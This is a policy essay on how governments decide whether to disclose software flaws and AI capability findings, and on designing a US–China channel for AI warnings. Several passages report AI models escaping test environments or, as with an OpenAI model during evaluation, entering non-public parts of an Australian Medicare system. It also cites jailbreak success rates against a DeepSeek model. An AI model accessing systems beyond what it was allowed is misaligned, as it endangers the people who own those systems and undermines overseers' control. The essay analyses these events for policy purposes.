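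The same appendix lists the number of disclosed flaws that vendors later patched as "unknown", because the intelligence agencies do not collect it. This is a strange omission, since the reason for giving up a useful flaw is that someone will fix it.

AI has strained the process further. A board that debates flaws one at a time can handle a few dozen a year. Anthropic's researchers reported more than 5,000 vulnerabilities to open-source projects in about seven months, and an agency with access to similar models could find a great many too. Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argue that the coming surge in vulnerabilities means the United States must change how it keeps flaws for offensive use. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for a coordinated national and international approach to disclosure, and points to growing tension between the offensive and defensive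 uses of flaws as both the United States and China find them with AI.

The government's most visible change in 2026 was in how it handles flaws that others find. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for AI-found vulnerabilities that Trump's June order had called for (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Experts told Geller (2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*) that the government had promised too much, but they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Companies would have more reason to trust Gold Eagle if the government publicly ruled out keeping secret any flaw it received through the programme.

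### Britain's version

GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, published an outline of its own process in 2018. The process starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest, and an agency that wants to keep a flaw secret has to justify doing so. A panel of technical experts reviews each flaw first. If the panel cannot agree or wants to keep the flaw secret, the decision goes to a more senior board, and the hardest cases go to a committee led by the head of the NCSC.

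In Britain, the head of the NCSC, a defensive organisation, has the final say, whereas the secretariat of the American process belongs to an agency that does both offensive and defensive work. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, which also does both. An independent commissioner, usually a senior judge, oversees the British process. That process exempts flaws that an ally has already reviewed under a similar procedure and then shared with Britain, so if the United States decides to keep a flaw secret and shares it, Britain may keep it secret too without its own review.

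Neither process gives a foreign rival much reassurance. In both, the board considers how disclosure would affect the country's own citizens, companies and allies, so it would find it easy to keep secret a flaw that mainly exposed Chinese networks.

### The flaw that escaped

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a vulnerability in Windows network file sharing. An attacker could make a vulnerable machine run any program by sending it specially formed messages, without a password or anyone clicking a link. The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years before telling Microsoft.

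A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had begun leaking the NSA's tools in 2016. According to Dark Reading (2017), the leaks added to the demands for openness that led to the charter. Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw in March 2017, and the group published EternalBlue in April. On 12 May someone used it to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted a computer's files and displayed a ransom demand. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including some at Chinese universities and petrol stations, and British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack. In June NotPetya, which spread partly through the same Windows flaw, did even more expensive damage.

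Nobody outside the NSA can judge what the agency learned in those five years, so the case doesn't prove that governments should never hoard flaws, though it is often cited as proof. It does show two weaknesses in the usual way of deciding whether to disclose a flaw. The NSA lost its secret through a leak, a danger that an estimate based only on the chance of someone else finding the bug would have missed. The patch was also two months old when WannaCry struck, and many machines still did not have it. If Microsoft had learned of the flaw years earlier, more of the old machines would probably have been updated or replaced by then.

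### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

Two studies published in 2017 tried to measure the rate of rediscovery and came to rather different answers.

For the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart examined more than 200 zero-days found by a private research group they did not name. The flaws dated from 2002 to 2016, and more than half were still unknown to the public, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. Ablon and Bogart compared the collection with publicly known flaws and found that outsiders typically discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of it in a year. A zero-day in the collection lasted 6.9 years on average, although a quarter lasted less than about a year and a half and another quarter more than nine and a half years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’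 flaws hang around a long time* (2017).

Herr, Schneier and Morris used vendors' records of reported bugs and counted a rediscovery when two separate parties had reported the same one. The first version of their study, summarised in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year. People still quote that range, but the team lowered it three months later because some of the bugs labelled as duplicates in the database for Google's Chrome browser came from Google's own automatic testing or from one person who had reported the same bug twice.

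The revised version, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), covers more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, and gives an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome (195 of 1,798 flaws), 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android (77 of 352). It was only about 3.5% for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but that figure rests on two duplicates among 57 bugs. The revised version also drops a calculation from the first, which suggested that rediscovery of flaws the American government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year.

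The two studies' results differ mainly because they covered different bugs. Somebody had found and reported every flaw in the vendors' records, often in a popular browser that many people search in the hope of a reward. The private group's flaws were those it thought worth keeping, and were probably harder to find on average. The period also matters, because a vendor's record can show a second report only until the bug becomes public, after which nobody gains much by reporting it. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. In the RAND collection, fewer than 1% of the flaws became public within 90 days.

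For a government, 5.7% is probably the closer estimate, because the flaws an intelligence agency holds are more like a private collection than a public list of browser bugs. But Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the RAND study measured how often zero-days became public, while critics of hoarding worry that a rival agency will find one and also keep it secret, which neither study could measure. Even at a low annual rate, the risk grows over time. If 5.7% applied independently each year, the chance of at least one rediscovery over the five years that the NSA reportedly used EternalBlue would be about 25%.

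The Shadow Brokers' leak exposed part of the NSA's actual stock of vulnerabilities. Herr and colleagues mention that somebody else had already found one of the five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, or 20%. They rightly advise against reading much into this, since nobody knows how the five compare with the rest of the stock.

### What AI has done to the rate

Both studies come from a time when people found nearly all bugs by hand or with simple automated tools. An AI model first found a previously unknown vulnerability in 2024, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 alone had found more than 500.

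Open-source maintainers noticed the duplicates almost immediately. In April an engineer at the software company Red Hat wrote on Openwall's security mailing list that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Bagnall estimated in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a program for sharing files between different kinds of computer, were reported more than once. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools" (Help Net Security, *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, 2026).

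Valsorda (2026) goes further in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, and argues that embargoes matter much less than they did because attackers can now get the knowledge in a private report from their own models. He used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, and told new colleagues that a private report deserved a prompt answer because that knowledge was rare. He thinks the bottleneck for both attackers and defenders is now working out which of a model's many suspected bugs are real.

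Rediscovering a flaw may not require the newest models. Lawfare describes an experiment in which Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, built software to direct older commercial and open-weight models and used it to find bugs that Claude Mythos Preview had found. A hint about a flaw can also be enough to find it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer who knew only roughly what a problem concerned, but whose AI agents found an exploit before the public patch. This makes a secret harder to keep inside a large government, where many people may know roughly what a flaw is about.

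Some evidence points the other way. PentesterLab (2026) reports that Eddie Zhang tested whether several tools could find an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. One autonomous system searched for almost 12 hours and missed it. The leading models found it only some of the time, while a weaker model found it every time because Zhang's software made it go through the code file by file. Two searchers with equally good models may therefore find different bugs if they search differently.

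Nobody has repeated the 2017 studies with a proper sample from 2026. Bagnall's estimate of a third is an impression from one project and doesn't cover a fixed period, and people are pointing the same few tools at the same famous programs. An intelligence agency's best flaw may be in an obscure industrial controller whose code no outsider can feed to a model. Even so, the yearly rate for widely used software is unlikely to still be 5.7%.

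### When secrecy about a software flaw pays

A very simple model, with illustrative numbers, shows how much the rate matters. Let *V* be the value to a government of keeping a flaw secret for a year, *p* the chance that a hostile party rediscovers the flaw during that year, and *L* the loss if it does. Assume that disclosure leads to a patch that removes the loss completely. Secrecy then brings a gain of *V* and an expected loss of *pL*, so it is the better choice when *V* is greater than *pL*, or equivalently when *L* is less than *V*/*p*.

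| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Where the figure comes from | Secrecy pays if the loss is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart | about 17.5*V* |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, revised | about 7.9*V* |
| 20% | The top of their original range | 5*V* |
| 33% | Bagnall's impression of Samba, treated as a yearly rate | about 3*V* |

Suppose access through a flaw is worth $10 million a year. At the RAND rate, a government should keep the flaw secret unless a hostile discovery would cost more than about $175 million. That limit falls to $50 million if the rediscovery rate is 20%, and to $30 million if it is a third. Flaws in common operating systems can easily do more damage than any of these amounts, so the case for keeping them secret was weak even in 2017. The rise in rediscovery mainly changes the decision for flaws in less common products.

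The table treats every rediscovery as hostile, which exaggerates the danger. Most people who find bugs with AI report them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that Garrity of VulnCheck could confirm that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, which is about the same rate as for other bugs. A friendly rediscovery still reduces the value of secrecy, because the vendor then patches the flaw and the government loses its access. Ofonagoro's *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (2026) reports that the cryptographer Matthew Green argues that companies using AI to search their own code could shrink the whole supply of exploits. Agencies might respond by becoming less willing to disclose the few flaws they have left.

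The model also leaves out theft. If a government's exploit had a 2% chance each year of being stolen, as EternalBlue was from the NSA, the total yearly risk at the RAND rate would rise to about 7.7% and the limit would fall from 17.5*V* to 13*V*.

However, patches don't remove the whole loss, and they can cause problems of their own. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. It also describes a week of outages at organisations including Microsoft, Apple and the NSA, which suggested that the rush to install patches was breaking things. A government could argue that one more disclosure adds little when defenders already have more patches than they can install. This is a fair point about minor bugs but a poor reason to keep a serious one secret, since defenders would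 patch it first.

### When telling a rival about a capability pays

A capability finding needs a different calculation, because there is no patch and the news itself can help the rival. Suppose a state learns that its best model can do something dangerous. Let *p* now be the chance that a rival will have the same capability by some date if it hears nothing, and *q* the chance if the first state tells it, which is normally higher. Let *L* be the first state's loss if the rival gets the capability. Telling the rival allows some precautions that remove a share *s* of that loss, but the first state also loses an advantage worth *D*.

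Silence costs *pL* on average. Telling costs *q*(1 − *s*)*L* plus *D*. Telling therefore pays when

*D* < [*p* − *q*(1 − *s*)]*L*.

With *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.3, the bracket is 0.8 − 0.63, or 0.17, so the state should tell its rival if the advantage it gives up is worth less than 17% of the possible loss. If precautions remove only a tenth of the loss, the bracket becomes 0.8 − 0.81, which is slightly negative, and telling is never worthwhile, however small the advantage. These numbers are also illustrative, but the decision depends heavily on what defenders can do with the warning. In general, telling can be worthwhile only if *s* is greater than 1 − *p*/*q*, which is about 11% for these values of *p* and *q*.

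The same formula covers software. If a patch removes the whole loss, *s* is 1, the bracket is *p*, and disclosure is worthwhile when the value of secrecy is less than *pL*. How much the disclosure helps the rival doesn't matter, because there is nothing left to exploit. Capability findings are harder to share because their *s* is well below 1.

*s* may be even smaller, because it should include only the precautions that a government could not have taken in secret, and a government can warn its own power companies without telling a rival. A warning to a few large companies might stay secret for some months, but a warning to thousands of hospitals and water suppliers would not, so a government that wants all of them to prepare has more or less decided to tell its rivals too. The rival's own precautions also count toward *s* if they protect the first state, for example when a Chinese company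 patches a component that American firms use, or guards a model that criminals might otherwise steal.

### How far behind the rival is

The value of *p* depends on how quickly a following developer catches up with the leader. AISI estimated the gap on hacking tasks at four to seven months, and CAISI estimated a gap of about eight months for one Chinese model. If a rival is equally likely to need any length of time between four and eight months, it has an 80% chance of catching up within about seven months, which is one way to arrive at the 0.8 above. On the same assumption, if the news raises that chance to 0.9, it brings the rival's success forward by only about 12 days.

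The next table keeps that 12-day effect and changes how far ahead the government looks.

| Months ahead | *p* | *q* | Bracket if *s* = 0.3 | Bracket if *s* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.005 | −0.065 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| 7.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A government that looks only five months ahead has almost no reason to tell its rival about the finding, because the rival probably won't have the capability by then. One that looks nine months ahead expects the rival to develop the capability anyway, so sharing the finding does little harm and any precaution that results is a gain. Much of the disagreement between officials over secrecy may stem from how far ahead they are looking.

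A state gives up less of its advantage if it waits to disclose until its rival has nearly caught up. But each month of waiting also reduces the share of the loss that precautions can prevent, since a power company, for example, needs time to replace old equipment. The best time to disclose is probably when defenders have just enough time left to do the most useful work, which will be earlier for slow industries than for software companies.

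The estimates of the gap could be too low or too high. They compare models that testers could access, so a capability found in an unreleased model may take rivals longer to match. But Aspen Digital cites two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, as signs of how narrow the gap has become, and says a researcher has already used Kimi K3 to find new vulnerabilities. Provos's experiment also suggests that experts can get more out of older models than standard tests reveal. A gap of some months in hacking does not imply the same gap in biology, where a rival may lack the data or the laboratories.

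### Reciprocity and shared accidents

The formula treats the decision as a single event between two states with nothing in common. In practice, a state that shares a finding may get one back. If *c* is the chance that the rival responds with a finding it would otherwise have kept secret, and *B* is what that finding is worth, then *cB* counts in favor of sharing.

The states may also face accidents that neither wants. A developer that doesn't know its model can break out of a test environment may run it on a computer connected to the internet, and the damage need not stay in one country. This is a realistic worry, since models from both OpenAI and Anthropic got into real systems during tests in 2026. If telling the rival lowers the chance of such an accident by *a*, and the accident would cost the first state *A*, then *aA* goes on the same side. Telling now pays when

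*D* < [*p* − *q*(1 − *s*)]*L* + *cB* + *aA*.

In the unfavourable case above, precautions removed only a tenth of the loss. If *L* is 100 units and *D* is 5, the bracket contributes −1, which alone does not justify telling the rival. If the rival has a 30% chance of sharing a finding worth 10 units in return, that adds 3. If the warning also cuts by five percentage points the chance of an accident that would cause a loss of 80 units, that adds 4. The right-hand side is then 6, so telling is narrowly worthwhile.

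Of the two additions, the accident term is easier to rely on, because it holds even if the rival is neither grateful nor honest, as long as it wants to avoid harming itself. Reciprocity is less reliable because a state cannot see what its rival has kept back and may receive only outdated findings. A report on how a model escaped its test environment can also give away less advantage than one on how well a model attacks networks, if it leaves out the exploits the model used. States unwilling to discuss their models' offensive abilities might still find it worthwhile to exchange warnings about accidents.

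### An equities process for capabilities

The American charter covers weaknesses in information systems, so a finding that a model can take over a network would fall outside it. The board would consider any vulnerability that an agency found using the model, but not the capability itself. Officials could extend a similar process to capabilities, and parts of it would work well. Written criteria would require them to ask who is exposed and how soon a rival will catch up, and a board drawn from several departments would keep an intelligence agency from deciding alone.

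Other parts of the VEP would need to change. Its board reviews the flaws it has kept secret once a year. A rival that trails by four to eight months would probably catch up before the first review, so a board for AI capabilities would have to review its secret findings every month or two. The health department has no permanent seat on the current board and would need one for any finding about biological weapons. The board would also need more than two options, since a government can warn a few companies, its allies, a rival or everyone, and can choose how much to tell each.

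A government also has less control over a capability finding than over a flaw that its own hackers discovered. The finder is usually a private company, which may want to announce the result or sell the model. Once Anthropic publicly described Mythos Preview in April 2026, no government could keep the model's existence secret from its rivals. An equities board could have influenced the announcement only if the company had told officials early enough and been willing to wait for their answer.

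## What a channel between rival states could carry

A government that decides to tell a rival about a dangerous capability must choose whom to contact and how much to say. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, but neither has said publicly whether it will carry warnings based on tests as well as news of accidents.

### What already exists

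The closest thing to a worldwide rule on disclosure is a voluntary United Nations norm on software vulnerabilities. Government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on it in 2015 as one of eleven norms for states' behaviour in cyberspace. Under the norm, states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about available remedies. Each government can decide what counts as responsible, and the United States and China have still kept some flaws for their own hackers. The norm also gives little guidance on sharing findings about AI capabilities, because it depends on a remedy existing.

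Another norm on the list asks states not to attack each other's computer emergency response teams, or to use their own teams for attacks. These teams are an important point of contact between governments on software flaws. China's CNCERT/CC and its American counterpart both belong to FIRST, an international forum in which response teams exchange warnings. A team can send a patch or a list of infected machines abroad without waiting for diplomats, but it would need different expertise to judge a claim about what an AI model can do.

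The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a *Foreign Affairs* article, Knight and Singer (2026) blame the failure on mismatched delegations, with the United States sending technical experts and China sending diplomats more concerned with foreign policy and controls on computer chips.

Concern about Claude Mythos Preview gave the United States and China a reason to try again. MacCarthy and Schonander argued on 8 May 2026 that it made a new dialogue timely (*Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, 2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing the following week, they agreed to hold one, according to Xinhua (*China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed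 a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). The proposal left out controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Leaving them out was probably wise, given what had happened in Geneva.

Within a week both governments had announced the channel and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other.

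In November, Bessent said that each government would quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. The two sides also planned to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert.

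Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, so it does not settle what the incident channel is for. The planned exchange on testing is closer to sharing capability findings, though it may cover only testing methods.

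A recent accident shows why even a narrow incident channel would be useful. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of a system that reports statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The company found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's system, officials there might well have taken it for American espionage. EconoTimes reports a similar argument from Christopher LaRoche, that without shared criteria for giving notice, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

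### What the nuclear and health treaties require

Two older agreements oblige states to give notice of dangers that cross borders. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident dates from September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl. The Soviet government had said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Under the convention, a state whose nuclear accident may affect other countries must immediately tell them what happened, when and where. It must then supply information to help them limit the harm, such as weather conditions and the expected spread of the radioactive material. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional.

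The International Health Regulations, last fully rewritten in 2005, require governments to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about events that may become international emergencies. Officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could easily spread abroad, and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to any two questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. The WHO can also ask a government about rumours, and the government must at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours.

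| | Nuclear accident convention | Health regulations | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release of radioactive material that may cross a border | An event that meets two of four criteria | A "serious incident", with no published definition |
| Time limit | Immediately | 24 hours after assessment | "Swiftly", in Bessent's account |
| Recipient | Affected states and the International Atomic Energy Agency | The WHO | The other government; no office named |

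Both agreements require reports only after something has happened. A laboratory that learned how to make a virus more contagious would have nothing to report under the health regulations unless the virus escaped or somebody fell ill. Similarly, a government that finds that a model can black out a city has no incident to report until the model, or someone using it, attacks something.

Outsiders can also discover an event more easily than a test result. The Soviet Union could not hide Chernobyl for long because wind carried radioactive material to Sweden, and infected travellers can reveal an outbreak. A test result leaves no such trace outside the building, so a treaty on capability findings would depend much more on each government's honesty. Even the existing duties to report events do not always produce prompt reports. The WHO says it first learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan in December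 2019 from a statement on the local health authority's website.

### Arguments about how much to share

Knight and Singer propose that American and Chinese experts share test methods but not results. The experts would discuss how to organise red teams (groups that try to make a model misbehave) and when to use other language models in place of human testers. They could also compare ways of running laboratory studies that use harmless substances to measure whether AI helps people make dangerous ones. They would keep secret the exact tactics that get a model to misbehave, the biological or chemical knowledge involved, and any safeguard whose explanation would reveal how a model works.

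A strong argument for sharing testing methods is that each country is exposed to the other's careless testing. In US government research, standard jailbreaks got harmful answers from a DeepSeek model 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. A criminal can use the DeepSeek model against an American hospital, so the United States gains if Chinese developers get better at testing. But a hospital cannot protect itself with a testing method. If American testers found something urgent, a rule that let the two countries share only methods would leave Chinese defenders waiting until Chinese testers found it too.

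Other writers propose that the two countries share some findings about dangers common to both. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends starting with information that each side loses little by sharing, about threats where the two governments' interests generally align, and expanding from there. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls for the two countries to agree on how to define urgent safety concerns and to share some AI research. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, would limit reports to shared risks, such as malfunctions, misuse by criminals or terrorists, and the theft of a model by a third party, and leave attacks by one state on the other to different channels.

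One precedent dates from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) argues that this was possible because both countries wanted to prevent an accidental war and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A warning about AI attacks on power stations could also serve a shared interest, since neither government wants criminals to have that ability. It would be harder to share safely, because the sender has to explain the defence without revealing how the attack works.

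The most cautious position is to share nothing that could help a rival. The main reason, given in RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), is that technology for making AI safer is often dual-use. A government also cannot take back a technique once it has shared it, and it can be difficult to tell in advance what is harmless. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". Testers can use this instruction to find out the best a model can do, but it also makes models better at many ordinary tasks, and some developers have built it into their products.

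This is a good reason to leave information out of a report, but not to avoid contact altogether. RAND itself finds that earlier contact helped the United States and the Soviet Union share nuclear safety technology, while a lack of contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan even when other circumstances were favourable. The United States may therefore need some engagement now if it wants the option of sharing more later.

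### Which kinds of cooperation are risky

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in working with a rival on AI safety:

- the work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere;
- it could help the rival catch up or get ahead;
- it could expose other secrets, such as how a country protects its power grid;
- it could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

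They then apply these criteria to four areas of research. They consider cooperation less risky on verification (ways to check claims about AI systems) and on shared protocols, such as safety standards. Cooperation on shared computing infrastructure and evaluations is harder. Joint testing can require each side to give the other access to its models, and a method for measuring a dangerous ability can help someone trying to build it.

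Bucknall and colleagues are less favourable to sharing test methods than Knight and Singer, but the disagreement is fairly small, since both groups would withhold the techniques that draw out a model's most dangerous abilities. Bucknall and colleagues would start with less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. That is prudent, although it would postpone work on the abilities that most need a warning system.

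Protocols are particularly relevant because, in Bucknall and colleagues' classification, they include a common definition of an AI incident and rules on who should tell whom about one. The US–China channel lacks both, and officials can write them without exchanging secrets. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) similarly recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he describes as modest and pragmatic but vital.

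### One warning at five levels of detail

Bucknall and colleagues' criteria for joint research also help in deciding what to put in a single warning. Suppose American government testers find that an unreleased model can take over a simulated electricity network without human help. It succeeds in 7 of 20 attempts, usually by getting into the accounts that equipment makers use for remote maintenance. Chinese grid companies use similar accounts. The testers expect other developers, including Chinese ones, to match the model in about six months.

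The United States could tell China any of the following:

| Level of detail | Message | What China could do with it | What it gives away | Could China check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | American testers have found a serious new capability | Ask questions and put a few officials on alert | Little, if everyone expects such progress | Not at the time |
| Domain and severity | A model can attack electricity networks unaided, and grid companies should act within weeks | Alert the right ministry and test Chinese models | The goal is achievable | Partly, with its own tests |
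| Defences | Switch off unneeded maintenance accounts, require a second person to approve logins, and practise running substations by hand | Protect its grid | A hint about how the attack works | Yes, its engineers can judge the advice |
| Test method | The type of simulated network, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the scoring rules | Run a similar test | A yardstick for anyone building such a model | Yes, by running the test |
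| How testers drew out the capability | The prompts, tools and extra training they used | Try to get the same result from a Chinese model | Much of the attack itself | Yes, by reproducing the capability |

A bare notice that a finding exists resembles Project Zero's notices about unpatched bugs. It would not help a grid company, but it could start a conversation. The United States could also attach a hash of the full report, as Anthropic did for its unpatched vulnerabilities. If China later saw the report, it could use the hash to confirm that the Americans had written the report before sending the notice.

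At the second level, a recommended response is more useful than a precise score. With only 20 attempts, 7 successes are consistent with a true success rate between about 18% and 57%. A grid company would take much the same precautions at either rate. The exact score would mainly interest people comparing American and Chinese models, so the sender loses little by leaving it out.

The advice on defences is the most valuable part of the warning. Chinese engineers could see that unused maintenance accounts are a danger without trusting the United States, and they could follow the advice even if they suspected that the Americans had exaggerated the finding. A skilled attacker who read the advice would look at maintenance accounts first, but these are already an obvious target. The sender should describe defences in general terms to avoid revealing weaknesses in its own grid. It should also send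 written advice rather than software, which the receiver might reasonably suspect of containing a backdoor.

If the model exploited a specific bug in a maintenance program, the testers should report the bug to the program's maker through ordinary coordinated disclosure. The patch would then protect both countries, and the warning between governments would not need to mention the bug.

Test methods are safer to share before anyone has a finding to report. If American and Chinese experts had already agreed on a general design for a simulated network, either country could warn that a model had passed the test, and the other would know roughly what that meant. The United States would still build its own version privately, because a simulation based on a real grid would reveal too much. Developers might train models to do well on the shared test, although leading companies already have plenty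 of hacking tests to target.

The warning should not include any of the prompts, tools or training methods used to draw out the capability. Sharing them would raise the rival's chance of getting the capability while doing little to help its defenders.

A claim usually becomes easier to check as the sender reveals more of the attack. Advice on defences is the exception, because the receiver can judge it without learning how to carry out the attack. A sensible standard warning would therefore cover the first three levels, and experts would discuss general test methods separately.

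### Designing the channel

A channel built only for incidents would miss the electricity finding. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and demands an urgent, large-scale response, and they deliberately exclude slower problems. The exclusion makes sense for a hotline, which officials will ignore if it rings too often, but capability findings therefore need their own trigger.

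The health regulations offer a model for deciding when to warn. Officials could ask whether criminals are likely to have the capability within a year, whether an attack could cause serious harm in the other country, and whether the government has already warned many companies at home. The government would send a warning if the answer to any two questions is yes and defenders can do something useful in time. The third question matters because a secret known to hundreds of companies will probably reach the rival anyway. A reluctant government might warn fewer of its own companies to avoid the duty, which is a reason to begin with a voluntary arrangement, as Elmgren and Koh recommend for incidents.

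States can also share capability findings more slowly than news of an accident. Officials need to reach each other within minutes or hours if a model is attacking hospitals, but a monthly meeting of technical staff would do for a danger several months away. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue based on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea. Participants would set up procedures for incidents, develop shared definitions, exchange routine information about risks and review incidents afterwards. Capability findings would fit well among the routine exchanges.

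Elmgren and Koh prefer that civilian bodies run the channel, because governments tend to cut military contacts during political disputes. On the American side, they suggest the State Department, with technical help from CAISI, which already tests models for developers. On the Chinese side, the hosts could be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China. This arrangement would put a diplomat and a technical specialist on each side, avoiding the mismatch that Knight and Singer blame for the failure in Geneva.

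The Cyberspace Administration is also one of the three bodies that issued the RMSV, so American officials would have to assume that other Chinese agencies might see what they sent. Chinese officials would have similar doubts, since CAISI could pass their reports to the NSA. A third country could hold the technical conversations with each side instead. Knight and Singer suggest that Britain could do this through its AI Security Institute. But Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, so Beijing might not consider it neutral.

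An embargo should have a fixed end date because there will be no patch to end it. In the electricity example, the Americans could spend 30 days repeating the test and warning their largest grid companies, then tell China. After another 30 days, both governments could publish a general warning. If the estimate of six months was right, smaller companies and other countries would still have about four months to prepare. The first 30 days would give the United States an advantage, but its security officials may not agree to share the finding without one. Publication would also limit how long either government could exploit information that most defenders do not have.

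China could promise to use a warning only for defence, but, as with the RMSV, the United States would have almost no way to check. The nuclear accident convention is more realistic and lets a state use the information it receives without restriction, unless the sender provided it in confidence. The designers of an AI channel could likewise assume that every recipient will use whatever it learns, and limit the channel to information the sender could tolerate an intelligence service reading.

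### False alarms, boasts and silence

A channel for capability findings will sometimes carry false alarms. A model may take over a simulated network but fail against a real one that has people watching for intruders. Suppose 10% of the models tested could attack a defended power grid, and the test flags 90% of those models and 10% of the rest. Of every 100 models, it would flag 9 that could attack the grid and 9 that could not, so half of all warnings would be false.

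If the testers sent a warning only when a second, equally accurate and independent test agreed, about one warning in ten would be false. But they would miss 19% of the dangerous models instead of 10%, and would lose some time. In practice more of the warnings would be false, because two simulations may share the same fault, such as having no active defenders. The sender should therefore state whether an independent team has repeated the test and whether anyone was defending the network, and should be able to withdraw a warning without embarrassment.

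A government might also use a warning to boast. A warning that an American model can black out a city would be useful to Chinese defenders, but it could also be a threat, or an attempt to make China spend money on the wrong defences. Chinese officials would find it hard to tell these motives apart, but they could check whether the message contains practical advice, since a government that only wants to impress its rival has no need to explain how to stop an attack. They could also check whether the sender is following its own advice, and would have reason to doubt the warning if American grid companies were leaving their maintenance accounts open.

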